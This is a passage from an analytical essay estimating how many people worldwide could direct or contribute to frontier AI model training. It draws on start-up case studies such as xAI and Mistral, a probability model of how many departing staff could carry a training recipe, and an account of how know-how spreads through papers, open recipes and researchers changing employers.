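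Some people leave one counted laboratory for another, so they can be counted twice. The central estimate deducts 5% for this. The low estimate deducts 15%, as if nearly everyone who left went to a rival, and the high estimate deducts 2%. The central estimate also adds 15% for people who have left all the counted laboratories. That follows if a tenth of the staff leave each year, their know-how stays current for two and a half years, and three in five of them go to start-ups, universities or investment firms. The low estimate adds 5% and the high estimate adds 40%.

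### The result for the first two definitions

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| People per laboratory who could direct a run | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| People per laboratory who have mastered a component | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share counted twice | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Leavers, relative to those inside | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| **People who could direct a run** | **about 20** | **about 180** | **about 1,000** |
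| **People who have mastered a component** | **about 670** | **about 4,800** | **about 21,000** |

The central estimate for directing a run is 11 × 15 = 165 people, less 5% for double counting, plus 15% for leavers. The ends of the ranges are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. The central estimates under the two definitions differ by a factor of 27, which is more than most of the published estimates differ from one another.

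Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows where the uncertainty comes from.

| Input changed from low to high | People who could direct a run | People who have mastered a component |
|---|---|---|
| People per laboratory | 60 to 600 | 1,800 to 12,000 |
| Laboratories | 80 to 250 | 2,200 to 6,600 |
| Leavers | 165 to 220 | 4,400 to 5,900 |
| Share counted twice | 160 to 185 | 4,300 to 5,000 |

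The number of people per laboratory is the input that matters most under both definitions. It also has the weakest evidence, because it depends on what counts as being able to do the work. An outsider with every laboratory's complete staff list would still have to decide who could direct a run, and the staff would disagree about this too.

Double counting hardly matters, though it would be very hard to correct properly. The September DeepSeek list contains two people called Yao Li, two called Xinyu Yang and two called Zhixuan Chen. The names Ke Xu and Ning Wang each appear once under research and once under business. Some people use only initials, and the J.Q. Zhu listed in April may be the Jiaqi Zhu listed in September. Matching names across a dozen companies would produce many false duplicates and miss real ones.

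These calculations also wrongly treat every laboratory as average. Google probably has several times as many specialists as a Chinese start-up, but it may not have several times as many people who could direct a run, since each project has room for only a few. If the number of experienced leaders grows in proportion to staff, the high value for the large American laboratories is too low. DeepSeek's veterans are about 9% of its author pool, and the same share of the Gemini list would be nearly 300 people.

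### People who could work from public methods

The third definition needs a different calculation because most of the people it covers never worked at a frontier laboratory. They fall into three groups.

Some are specialists at the frontier laboratories. The central case assumes that half of these specialists could train a complete model. The low and high values are a quarter and three quarters.

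Others work at organisations that train sizeable models further from the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), about the size of the run whose loss Marin predicted in advance. If each organisation had made three of them, there would be about 100 organisations outside the frontier group. The low and high values are 50 and 200. The smaller lists give some guidance on the number of capable people at each organisation. The IQuest core group has eight people, and A.X K2 had 20 model and infrastructure engineers, or 40 engineers including those who worked on data.

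The last group consists of people with the right training who work elsewhere, often in universities. The United States awarded 1,689 doctorates in artificial intelligence and computer science in 2022. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awards more AI-relevant doctorates than the United States does, so doubling the American number gives a cautious figure for the world. Five years of graduates at that rate make about 16,900 people. The central case assumes that 10% of them could do the work and aren't in either of the other groups, with low and high values of 2% and 25%.

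| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at frontier laboratories | 170 | 2,400 | 15,700 |
| Staff of other organisations that train models | 400 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Other recent doctoral graduates | 340 | 1,700 | 4,200 |
| **Total** | **about 900** | **about 6,100** | **about 28,000** |

This is the least reliable of the three estimates. Its largest uncertainty is the number of component specialists, which comes from the previous estimate. Using the high number instead of the low one, with everything else at its central value, raises the total from about 4,000 to about 14,000. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out people without doctorates who learned from open-source projects, and because the methods have become much better documented since those doctorates were awarded. But training a small model in a university course is very different from managing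 hundreds of chips for weeks, so the 25% in the high case is generous.

The total for the third definition is only slightly larger than the second's, although the task is much easier. This is because a frontier laboratory employs hundreds of specialists in narrow jobs, and many of them have no reason to learn the rest of the work.

### How the published estimates fit

Luan's figure of fewer than 150 people fits the first definition well. For five American laboratories, the central inputs give about 80 people who could direct a run, and raising the number per laboratory from 15 to 25 gives about 140. The same method gives 3,300 component specialists for those laboratories, so the other 500 people Luan counted as valuable contributors would be about 15% of them. He may have meant only the best specialists, or only those he might hire.

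Taken literally, Rao's couple of hundred job candidates fall under the third definition, but even the low estimate for that definition is about 900. His number makes sense only if he was already excluding people whose experience was on small models, or people he had no chance of hiring. He later agreed that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, which is consistent with almost the whole range for the first definition.

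The Reuters range of a few dozen to about a thousand is nearly the same as the range for people who could direct a run, about 20 to about 1,000. The match is partly luck, because the recruiters were counting star researchers rather than people who could direct a run. The "few hundred" that the press later reported without a source is close to the central estimate if Chinese laboratories are included.

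Aschenbrenner says "thousands" of people have access to important secrets, which is about the size of the second group, since five American laboratories with 600 specialists each would have 3,000. But he was counting people with access, not people who have mastered the work, so the two groups may not contain the same people.

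## How small a team can build a frontier model?

Start-ups can be used to check the central estimate of 15 people per laboratory who could direct a training run, which was a guess based on DeepSeek's author lists. A start-up begins with a few founders whose careers are public. If it gets close to the frontier quickly, a laboratory needs few experienced people to get started. But the successes are better known than the failures, and the successful companies all hired more people along the way.

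### xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with 11 other people. According to Gizmodo, they had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research and Tesla. Their past projects included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II.

Not all of the founders had trained large language models. Fortune's (2023) list of early staff included Kyle Kosic, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, and Toby Pohlen, who had spent more than six years at DeepMind. But it also included Greg Yang, a mathematician from Microsoft's research arm, and Ross Nordeen, who had managed technical programmes at Tesla. Probably well under 11 founders could have directed a frontier training run on the first day.

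xAI had a respectable model within four months. *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes a 33-billion-parameter prototype that came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests using half the training resources. xAI then spent two months improving the model's reasoning and coding to produce Grok-1. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Grok-1 scored 73%, against 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. It was further behind GPT-4 on school mathematics, scoring 62.9% against 92%.

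Leaked test questions could have inflated those scores, so xAI also hand-graded several models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam published after it had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59%, GPT-3.5 41% and GPT-4 68%. The new team had therefore passed GPT-3.5 about a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with that model, but it had not caught up with GPT-4.

Catching up took far more money and chips. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024). It raised another $6 billion in its next funding round. By then it had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that it said was fully operational in 122 days. The company's researchers said Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities*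 (2025).

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 19 months after xAI's launch. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that it scored 52% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 39% for DeepSeek-V3, the next best model without a special reasoning mode. With reasoning switched on, Grok 3 scored 85% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 80% for OpenAI's o3-mini. That setting used a large, unspecified amount of compute per answer, so the comparison somewhat favors Grok 3, but it was still a frontier model by any reasonable definition.

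Almost all the founders had stayed until then. Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy left in the month of Grok 3's release. By February 2026, six of the original 12 had left, including Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team (Fortune, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). By late March, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining, was one of the last to leave.

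Musk had written earlier that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The company may have struggled because its experts left, but the experts may also have left because the company was struggling or because SpaceX had just taken it over.

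### Mistral

The French company Mistral AI started with three founders in April 2023. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Chinchilla paper on scaling laws. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where they had helped build LLaMA, the open-weight model that Meta released that February. Investors gave them €105 million within weeks, before they had a product.

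Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 and beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the benchmarks the company reported. Its paper has 18 authors, four of whom are also among the 14 on Meta's LLaMA paper. This gives an idea of how much experience a team needs to match its old employer's open models. In December, when the company was eight months old, it released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that by the company's account matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks.

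Mistral had much less money than xAI, and it didn't publish how much compute it had used. Its early models were good for their size but did not lead overall. In February 2024, it claimed that its largest model ranked second to GPT-4 on MMLU among models available through an API. But that was almost a year after GPT-4's release, and Mistral did not take the overall lead in the following two years. A handful of people with recent, relevant experience could match the previous generation of models in less than a year, but that experience was not enough for them to overtake the leaders.

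### Meta's second attempt

Meta had ample money and chips, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it was released in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 that the company was training it on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a cluster about the size of Colossus. Meta was also criticised for submitting a specially tuned version to a popular public ranking, and it postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

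The comparison with Grok 3 is imperfect because Meta's released models used far less than its whole cluster, though Meta and xAI had similar clusters and only xAI got a leading model. Meta's documentation gives about 7.4 million chip-hours for the two models together. R&D World gives about 200 million for Grok 3, enough to keep 100,000 chips busy for 83 days. That figure comes from Wikipedia and may be quite wrong, but even a much lower one would leave a large gap. Meta owned the chips but didn't manage to turn them into a successful large model, and outsiders can't tell how much of that was due to a lack of know-how and how much to poor management.

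Zuckerberg responded by recruiting a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Zuckerberg's first list of 11 recruits included seven from OpenAI and others who had worked at Google and Anthropic. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a little over nine months later.

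Muse Spark was much stronger than Llama 4, but so were most models that serious developers released that spring, because the field had advanced for another year. Meta also kept increasing its spending on data centres, so the improvement cannot be credited to the recruits alone. Even so, Meta's experience is better evidence than xAI's for the value of experienced people, because Meta had plenty of money and chips before it hired them. Its existing engineers had also built Llama 3, a strong model in 2024. Meta had apparently slipped back from close to the frontier without losing its chips, and its leaders thought it lacked experienced people.

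### Famous founders without a frontier model

Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence both had highly sought-after staff. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Barret Zoph, who had led its post-training research, joined her. The company raised $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product in October. This was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. By the end of 2025 the company had not released a large general-purpose model of its own, and in January 2026 Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

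Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had around 20 staff. It had not released a model to the public by the end of that year.

Neither company's record shows that its staff couldn't build a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence said from the beginning that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so we would expect its silence whether its research is going well or badly. Thinking Machines chose to sell a tool that didn't depend on having a frontier model. Their records do show that star researchers and a few billion dollars don't produce such a model automatically or quickly. Anyone counting star researchers, as Reuters' recruiters did, would have put Sutskever near the top. But we can't tell from the number of people who could each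 run a project how many of those projects will exist.

David Luan's start-up, Adept, is a similar case, since he plainly had the experience and still ended up at Amazon.

| Company | Experienced core | Early money | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 11 co-founders besides Musk, mostly from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft | $12 billion in two rounds by the end of 2024 | Colossus, 100,000 chips | Above GPT-3.5 in about 4 months; frontier in 19 |
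| Mistral | 3 founders from DeepMind and Meta; 4 LLaMA authors by the first paper | €105 million | Unpublished | About GPT-3.5's level in 8 months |
| Meta's new laboratory | First list of 11 recruits, added to existing staff | Meta's own profits | Already had more than 100,000 chips | Muse Spark in a little over 9 months |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Several senior OpenAI researchers | $2 billion | Unpublished | Fine-tuning service by end of 2025 |
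| Safe Superintelligence | 3 founders, about 20 staff | About $3 billion | Unpublished | No public model by end of 2025 |

### People, chips and money

xAI gives the clearest view of what compute adds, because much of its leadership stayed in place while its compute grew enormously. The founders needed four months to get past GPT-3.5 and another 15 to reach the frontier. They learned and hired a good deal in those 15 months, but they also raised $12 billion and built Colossus, and it's hard to believe that the same people would have had the same result on the chips they used for Grok-1.

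More compute can also make up for less skill. According to R&D World, DeepSeek-V3 used about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly a seventieth of Grok 3's total. The chips differed, the figures for Grok 3 are shaky, and they don't show how much compute either company used for experiments beforehand. Still, Grok 3's lead of 13 percentage points on a mathematics test, with perhaps 70 times the chip-hours, doesn't suggest that xAI's team had better methods. It may have had worse ones and made up the difference with compute.

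A team needs money for experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it once experiments are counted.

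Experience partly substitutes for the budget for experiments. A researcher who remembers that a change to the optimizer worked very well on small models but failed on large ones can save her new employer a lot of money without inventing anything, because it doesn't have to repeat the experiments. Her memory is most useful when the new employer is doing roughly what the old one did, and less useful for experiments nobody has run.

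### Five to ten people, or hundreds

In April 2025, Sam Altman interviewed three OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-4.5. The model "took like hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording. By contrast, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought that retraining GPT-4 would probably take five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, which cites Business Insider.

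Paino's estimate of five to ten people referred to people at OpenAI in 2025. Windows Central applies it to GPT-4's "development process", which sounds as if ten people could repeat all the research behind GPT-4. Paino's example was GPT-4o, which he described as a model of GPT-4's calibre. OpenAI trained it with "a lot of the same stuff" that had come out of the GPT-4.5 research programme, and the run took far fewer people. Those people had OpenAI's code, clusters and data, and colleagues who had already solved the difficult problems. Ten people working outside OpenAI would need to replace all of that first.

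Daniel Selsam, another researcher on the project, gave a reason that also applies to outsiders: "Just finding out someone else did something — it becomes immensely easier." A team that knows the result is possible can treat a bad run as a fault to fix. Without that knowledge, it has to consider that the idea itself may be wrong, and it may give up on a good idea or spend months on a bad one.

OpenAI was attempting a new result with GPT-4.5. It began planning about two years before the model's release and spent about a year preparing, including several very large trial runs, before it started training. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the software used for GPT-4 would not have been enough. No single cluster had enough chips, so engineers had to train the model across several clusters at once. New chips also fail more often at first,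 before engineers learn how they behave.

Training went badly at first. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to finish started at about two years and fell as engineers fixed problems during the run. One fault caused a crash once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that people could have dismissed it. The team voted on several theories, and the one with the fewest votes was right. The cause was a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, the free software that much of the field uses. Most users never reach that part of the code. Once an engineer fixed it, several other faults with apparently different symptoms also disappeared.

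This is the strongest evidence in favour of people such as Luan, who think that judgement is scarce. The engineers were among the most experienced in the world, and the cause was still the one they thought least likely. They also said that worrying signs in a run turned out to be harmless about half the time. An outside team facing those signs would presumably have done worse, but a team repeating GPT-4.5 today wouldn't have to face all of them. Once PyTorch's developers correct the summing function, for example, later teams don't need to know about the bug.

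Experience doesn't guarantee success at something new either. The Information reported that after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it started work in late 2022 on Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. OpenAI had scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023 because the model ran less efficiently than the company had expected.

Grok-1 and Mixtral matched a result that OpenAI had reached about a year earlier, and their founders knew it could be done. Some of xAI's founders had worked on GPT-3.5. Grok 3 went further and beat released rivals on several tests, but other companies had already shown that longer training and reasoning through reinforcement learning worked. xAI was applying known methods at a larger scale, which is hard, as OpenAI's engineers found with GPT-4.5, but isn't the same as discovering that reasoning models work. None of these young companies shows that a dozen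 people can make a discovery like that.

### How many leavers would it take?

A simple calculation helps to explain why small groups can repeat a recipe. The numbers in it are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that a recipe has *m* parts and that each member of staff knows each part with probability *p*, independently of everything else. Now *k* people leave, chosen at random. The chance that a given leaver doesn't know a particular part is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of the *k* leavers knows it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one of them therefore knows it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The leavers need to know all *m* parts between them, which happens with probability

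(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*m*.

If the knowledge has ten parts and a tenth of the staff know each one, ten random leavers have about a 1% chance of knowing all ten parts between them. Twenty have a 27% chance and 40 have an 86% chance. The table also shows the chances if six of the parts are already public, so the leavers only need to know the other four, and if all ten are secret but only a twentieth of the staff know each one.

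| Random leavers | 10 parts, *p* = 0.1 | 4 parts, *p* = 0.1 | 10 parts, *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 27% | 60% | 1% |
| 30 | 65% | 84% | 9% |
| 40 | 86% | 94% | 25% |

The number of parts matters much less than the share of staff who know each part. If 10% of staff know each part (*p* = 0.1), a group of 26 random leavers has an even chance of knowing all ten parts. With 100 parts, the group needs 48 people. If only 2% of staff know each part, the group needs 134 people to have the same chance of knowing all ten. A laboratory that wants to make its recipe hard to carry away would do better to limit how many people know each part than to divide the recipe into more parts.

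Recruiters can choose people who know several parts, so a team can be much smaller than one picked at random. In a laboratory with 400 specialists, the same assumptions imply that about 28 know three or more of the ten parts. Three of those 28 could know nine different parts between them, and a fourth person could supply the tenth. Four well-chosen people would therefore cover all ten parts, which would take 40 people picked at random. Mistral had roughly four LLaMA authors when it published its first paper, but the numbers in this estimate are made up, so the match is a coincidence.

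Recruiters have to know whom to ask, which is easiest for a founder who has just left the laboratory they are recruiting from. Luan's preference for people who have been through earlier training attempts also makes sense here, because they are the most likely to know several parts. If knowledge also clusters by team, so that a few managers know every part and everyone else knows one, choosing well matters even more than the independent model suggests, because ten random people from the data team might know only one part between them.

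But people know how to do things with particular tools. Someone may know the data pipeline well as a user of their old employer's software but be unable to rebuild it. If only half of those who know a part could rebuild it from scratch, the effective *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance for 40 random leavers drops from 86% to 25% (last column). xAI's engineers wrote much of their own training software in their first months because, according to *Announcing Grok*, a team that small would spend all its time on maintenance if its infrastructure kept breaking. Good public manuals and free software such as PyTorch reduce this problem.

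The model also overstates the effect of gaps. A group that lacks one part of a recipe can hire someone who knows it, read about a substitute or work it out by experiment, so the gap adds months and compute to the project rather than ending it. But the model understates the difficulty of combining the parts, which interact. Four people who know ten parts between them may never have put them together.

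## How does know-how leave a laboratory?

Firms in other industries have rarely kept new technology to themselves for long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon technical information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

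Citations suggest a slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used them to trace ideas through the American economy and found that science typically took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, while technology took 4.8 years at the same companies. Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, but a citation appears only after someone has worked with it and written up the result. The methods are too different to compare directly, but it makes sense that firms would hear about an idea before they put it to use.

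AI know-how can lawfully leave a laboratory through papers, complete open recipes, released products, job moves and conversation. Some of these convey little more than ideas, while others also convey the judgement needed to make those ideas work.

### Papers and technical reports

Papers spread ideas and algorithmic insights well. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google has since become more careful about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months and requiring several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted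 in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

A six-month delay in publishing may not hold rivals back much, since Mansfield found that rivals learned the details of a firm's products within about a year anyway. The papers that never get approval hold rivals back more, but outsiders can't count them.

The leading American firms also disclose less about the models they release. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers that no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of the largest systems. According to Fudan University's summary of the index, developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code and only four as fully open source.

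*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five, while Meta's score halved. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new questions and included Chinese companies for the first time. Many of the questions also concern usage policies and effects on society, not training. But some companies did stop disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

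Chinese and non-profit developers now publish much of what the leading American developers used to. DeepSeek's reports explain its architecture and training methods at length, and the K2 Team and Marin also release their code and logs. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 in the index, below the overall average. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest, but none of them is among the leading developers.

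DeepSeek publishes a lot about its methods but still scores badly because the index also covers data and compute, the inputs about which Wan and colleagues found the companies most secretive. Data matters more for know-how. A typical technical report describes the architecture in enough detail to rebuild it, but explains only in general terms which texts were used for training, in what proportions and after what filtering. DeepSeek says it improved the later stages of training between V4 and V4.1-Flash only through the data, so rivals had no new algorithm there to copy.

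### Complete open recipes

A few developers also publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did this for two models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release, which includes the code, the training logs, the intermediate checkpoints and the exact mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens used for pretraining. It also includes the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens that the mixture came from, so other people can test a different selection, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with fewer chips.

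Training the larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the earlier work of finding the best recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

The team also published some of its methods for making decisions. Small test models often do no better than guessing on mathematics or coding problems, so their scores can't show which data is better. The team measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which can improve long before the model gets the answer right. To decide which benchmarks belonged together, it collected 23,000 scores from 70 other models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. A beginner can now follow a written procedure to decide which small-scale results to trust, something an experienced researcher might have known from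 practice.

This worked less well in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory there is less developed, especially for reinforcement learning, so they had to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model. In one stage they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Someone who starts from the published model can use the team's settings, but changing the data or the model's size will probably require a new search.

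In the team's own tests, the result was close to the best open-weight models of its size. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, it scored 57.5% against Qwen 3's 67.3%. An outsider with this recipe and a few million dollars could therefore build a good model of this size. The recipe is much less useful for training a model ten or more times larger, because settings that worked at a smaller size can fail, as Marin's engineers found.

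People can now learn the basics of model training from courses. Seven contributors maintain a free library with a beginners' course and a tutorial on training a first small model, according to *OpenLanguageModel* (2026). Such courses should increase the number of people who can work from public methods, but they can't give students experience of a large training run.

### What a released product reveals

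Users of a closed model can see its answers, speed and price. They also learn that its capabilities are possible, which Selsam thought was a great help to anyone trying to repeat a result, but they learn little about how the developer achieved them. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcast's co-host Shawn Wang said that outsiders still didn't know the size of GPT-4 and had only rumours and hints about its architecture.

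Outsiders can learn more from open-weight models, because anyone can inspect the architecture and run experiments. But Wang pointed out that weights are useless without matching code, which outsiders can only sometimes reconstruct. The weights also don't show what data the developer trained them on, which can mislead people who study them.

Ettinger and colleagues describe an example from reinforcement learning. Researchers often test new methods on open-weight models whose training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, rewarding the model for the wrong things can appear to work as well as rewarding it for correct answers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the reward hardly matters. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders usually can't rule out that a model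 had already seen the questions.

A developer can also train its own model on a released model's outputs. This method, called distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without teaching anyone how to produce them. Fanelli compared the general problem to Soviet chip-making. He said a country could copy much of the finished product, but the process was hard to copy, so it soon fell behind again.

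### People who change employers

Only people can carry tacit knowledge from one laboratory to another, as the builders of the TEA laser found. AI researchers now change employers often, but nobody has a complete record of their moves.

The largest count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the Fortune journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki warned that it may have missed people with little public information about them. It also excluded managers, so it probably missed some people who could direct a training run. Zeki's total is more than four times the central estimate of 4,800 component specialists,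 but it includes robotics engineers and others who may never have worked on a language model.

The earlier estimate assumed that three in five leavers went to start-ups, universities or investment firms. If DeepMind is typical, no more than two in five do. That would reduce the allowance for leavers from 15% to 10% and the central estimate of people who could direct a run from about 180 to about 170, a change far smaller than the other uncertainties.

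According to Zeki, DeepMind also hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the number of hires per departure was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios partly reflect growth, because a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if a normal share of its staff leaves. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022.

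DeepMind may have gained language-model and multimodal specialists overall, although Nolan reports a "net loss" because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new staff. Two people joined for every one who left, so 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and the matching 200 hires about 31. The specialists who left may still have had more experience with DeepMind's models than those who joined.

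Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's stricter publication rules drove some people to leave. Five current and former employees instead told Nolan about cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. If Zeki is even partly right, DeepMind's attempt to keep its methods out of papers helped send people who knew those methods to its rivals.

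A study by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million professionals, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor, according to Fortune (2025). These ratios don't show how many people moved, and company size can skew them because a larger company has more staff who could leave.

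SignalFire measured the share of hires who were still at each company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. A third of OpenAI's hires had therefore left within two years, or about 18% a year. The figures cover employees in general, and people who build models may leave at a different rate.

Lists of named researchers are easier to check but much less complete. Keenable, a search company, has an AI tool that compiles such lists from public web pages, and its results vary a lot. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51 moves between January 2025 and 27 August 2026. Its *OpenAI supplied over half of every lab-to-lab researcher move* (2026) runs one day longer but lists only 31. OpenAI lost the most people in both, but in Keenable's *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor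 in the frontier talent shuffle*, 18 of 36 departures were from DeepMind. The list of 31 has 15 moves in 2026, while another Keenable list, covering only 2026, has 30 by 9 September.

The lists define "frontier laboratory" and "researcher" differently. Keenable's *The AI talent war*, for instance, counts 46 moves and excludes people in purely product roles. That would leave out Cat Wu, the head of product for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who went to OpenAI, according to Dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026). She may know a great deal about what makes such a tool succeed without knowing how to train the model behind it.

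All the lists miss unannounced moves, and there are probably many. If only one in 20 of the people Zeki tracked left in a year, that would be more than 1,000 departures. The lists show where well-known researchers went, such as the ten who joined Meta in June 2025, but they are a poor guide to how many specialists moved.

### The same people moving again

Some of the best-known researchers have moved more than once. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz each moved in January 2026 and again in August, according to Keenable. Another researcher worked at four laboratories in 15 months. Axios described the leading companies as one tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool. Its latest example was Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, who had announced she was leaving and was reportedly about to rejoin OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

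Noam Shazeer left Google to start a company, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for him to come back and work on projects including its Gemini models. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. He had become a co-leader of Gemini, so he presumably knew a lot about how Google built it.

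Moves like these make the leading laboratories' knowledge more alike, because each new employer gets someone who has seen how a rival works. They don't directly increase the number of people with the know-how, which grows when the person who moves teaches colleagues who lack it. This happens more at a young company or a laboratory that is behind than at one whose staff already know most of what the newcomer knows.

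The old employer can lose know-how too. Axios noted that research depends on teams that have worked together for a long time and that frequent departures can interrupt projects. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people credited on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had left. Any knowledge that existed only in how those 29 people worked together is now hard for DeepMind to use, and the new employers don't have it either unless enough of those who left moved to the same place.

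### Why California matters

In many places, employers can use non-compete agreements to stop people who leave from joining a rival for a time. London-based DeepMind has barred some employees from joining rivals for months after they leave, and has put some senior researchers on paid leave for a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California, which refuses to enforce almost all such agreements, so a researcher there can leave one of these companies and immediately start work at another.

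The law still protects trade secrets, so employees who leave can't take code or documents with them. But Wang pointed out that they can take the knowledge they gained at work, and he thought this spread a good deal of it among the big laboratories. Courts can't easily separate the secrets people remember from the experience that makes them good at their jobs.

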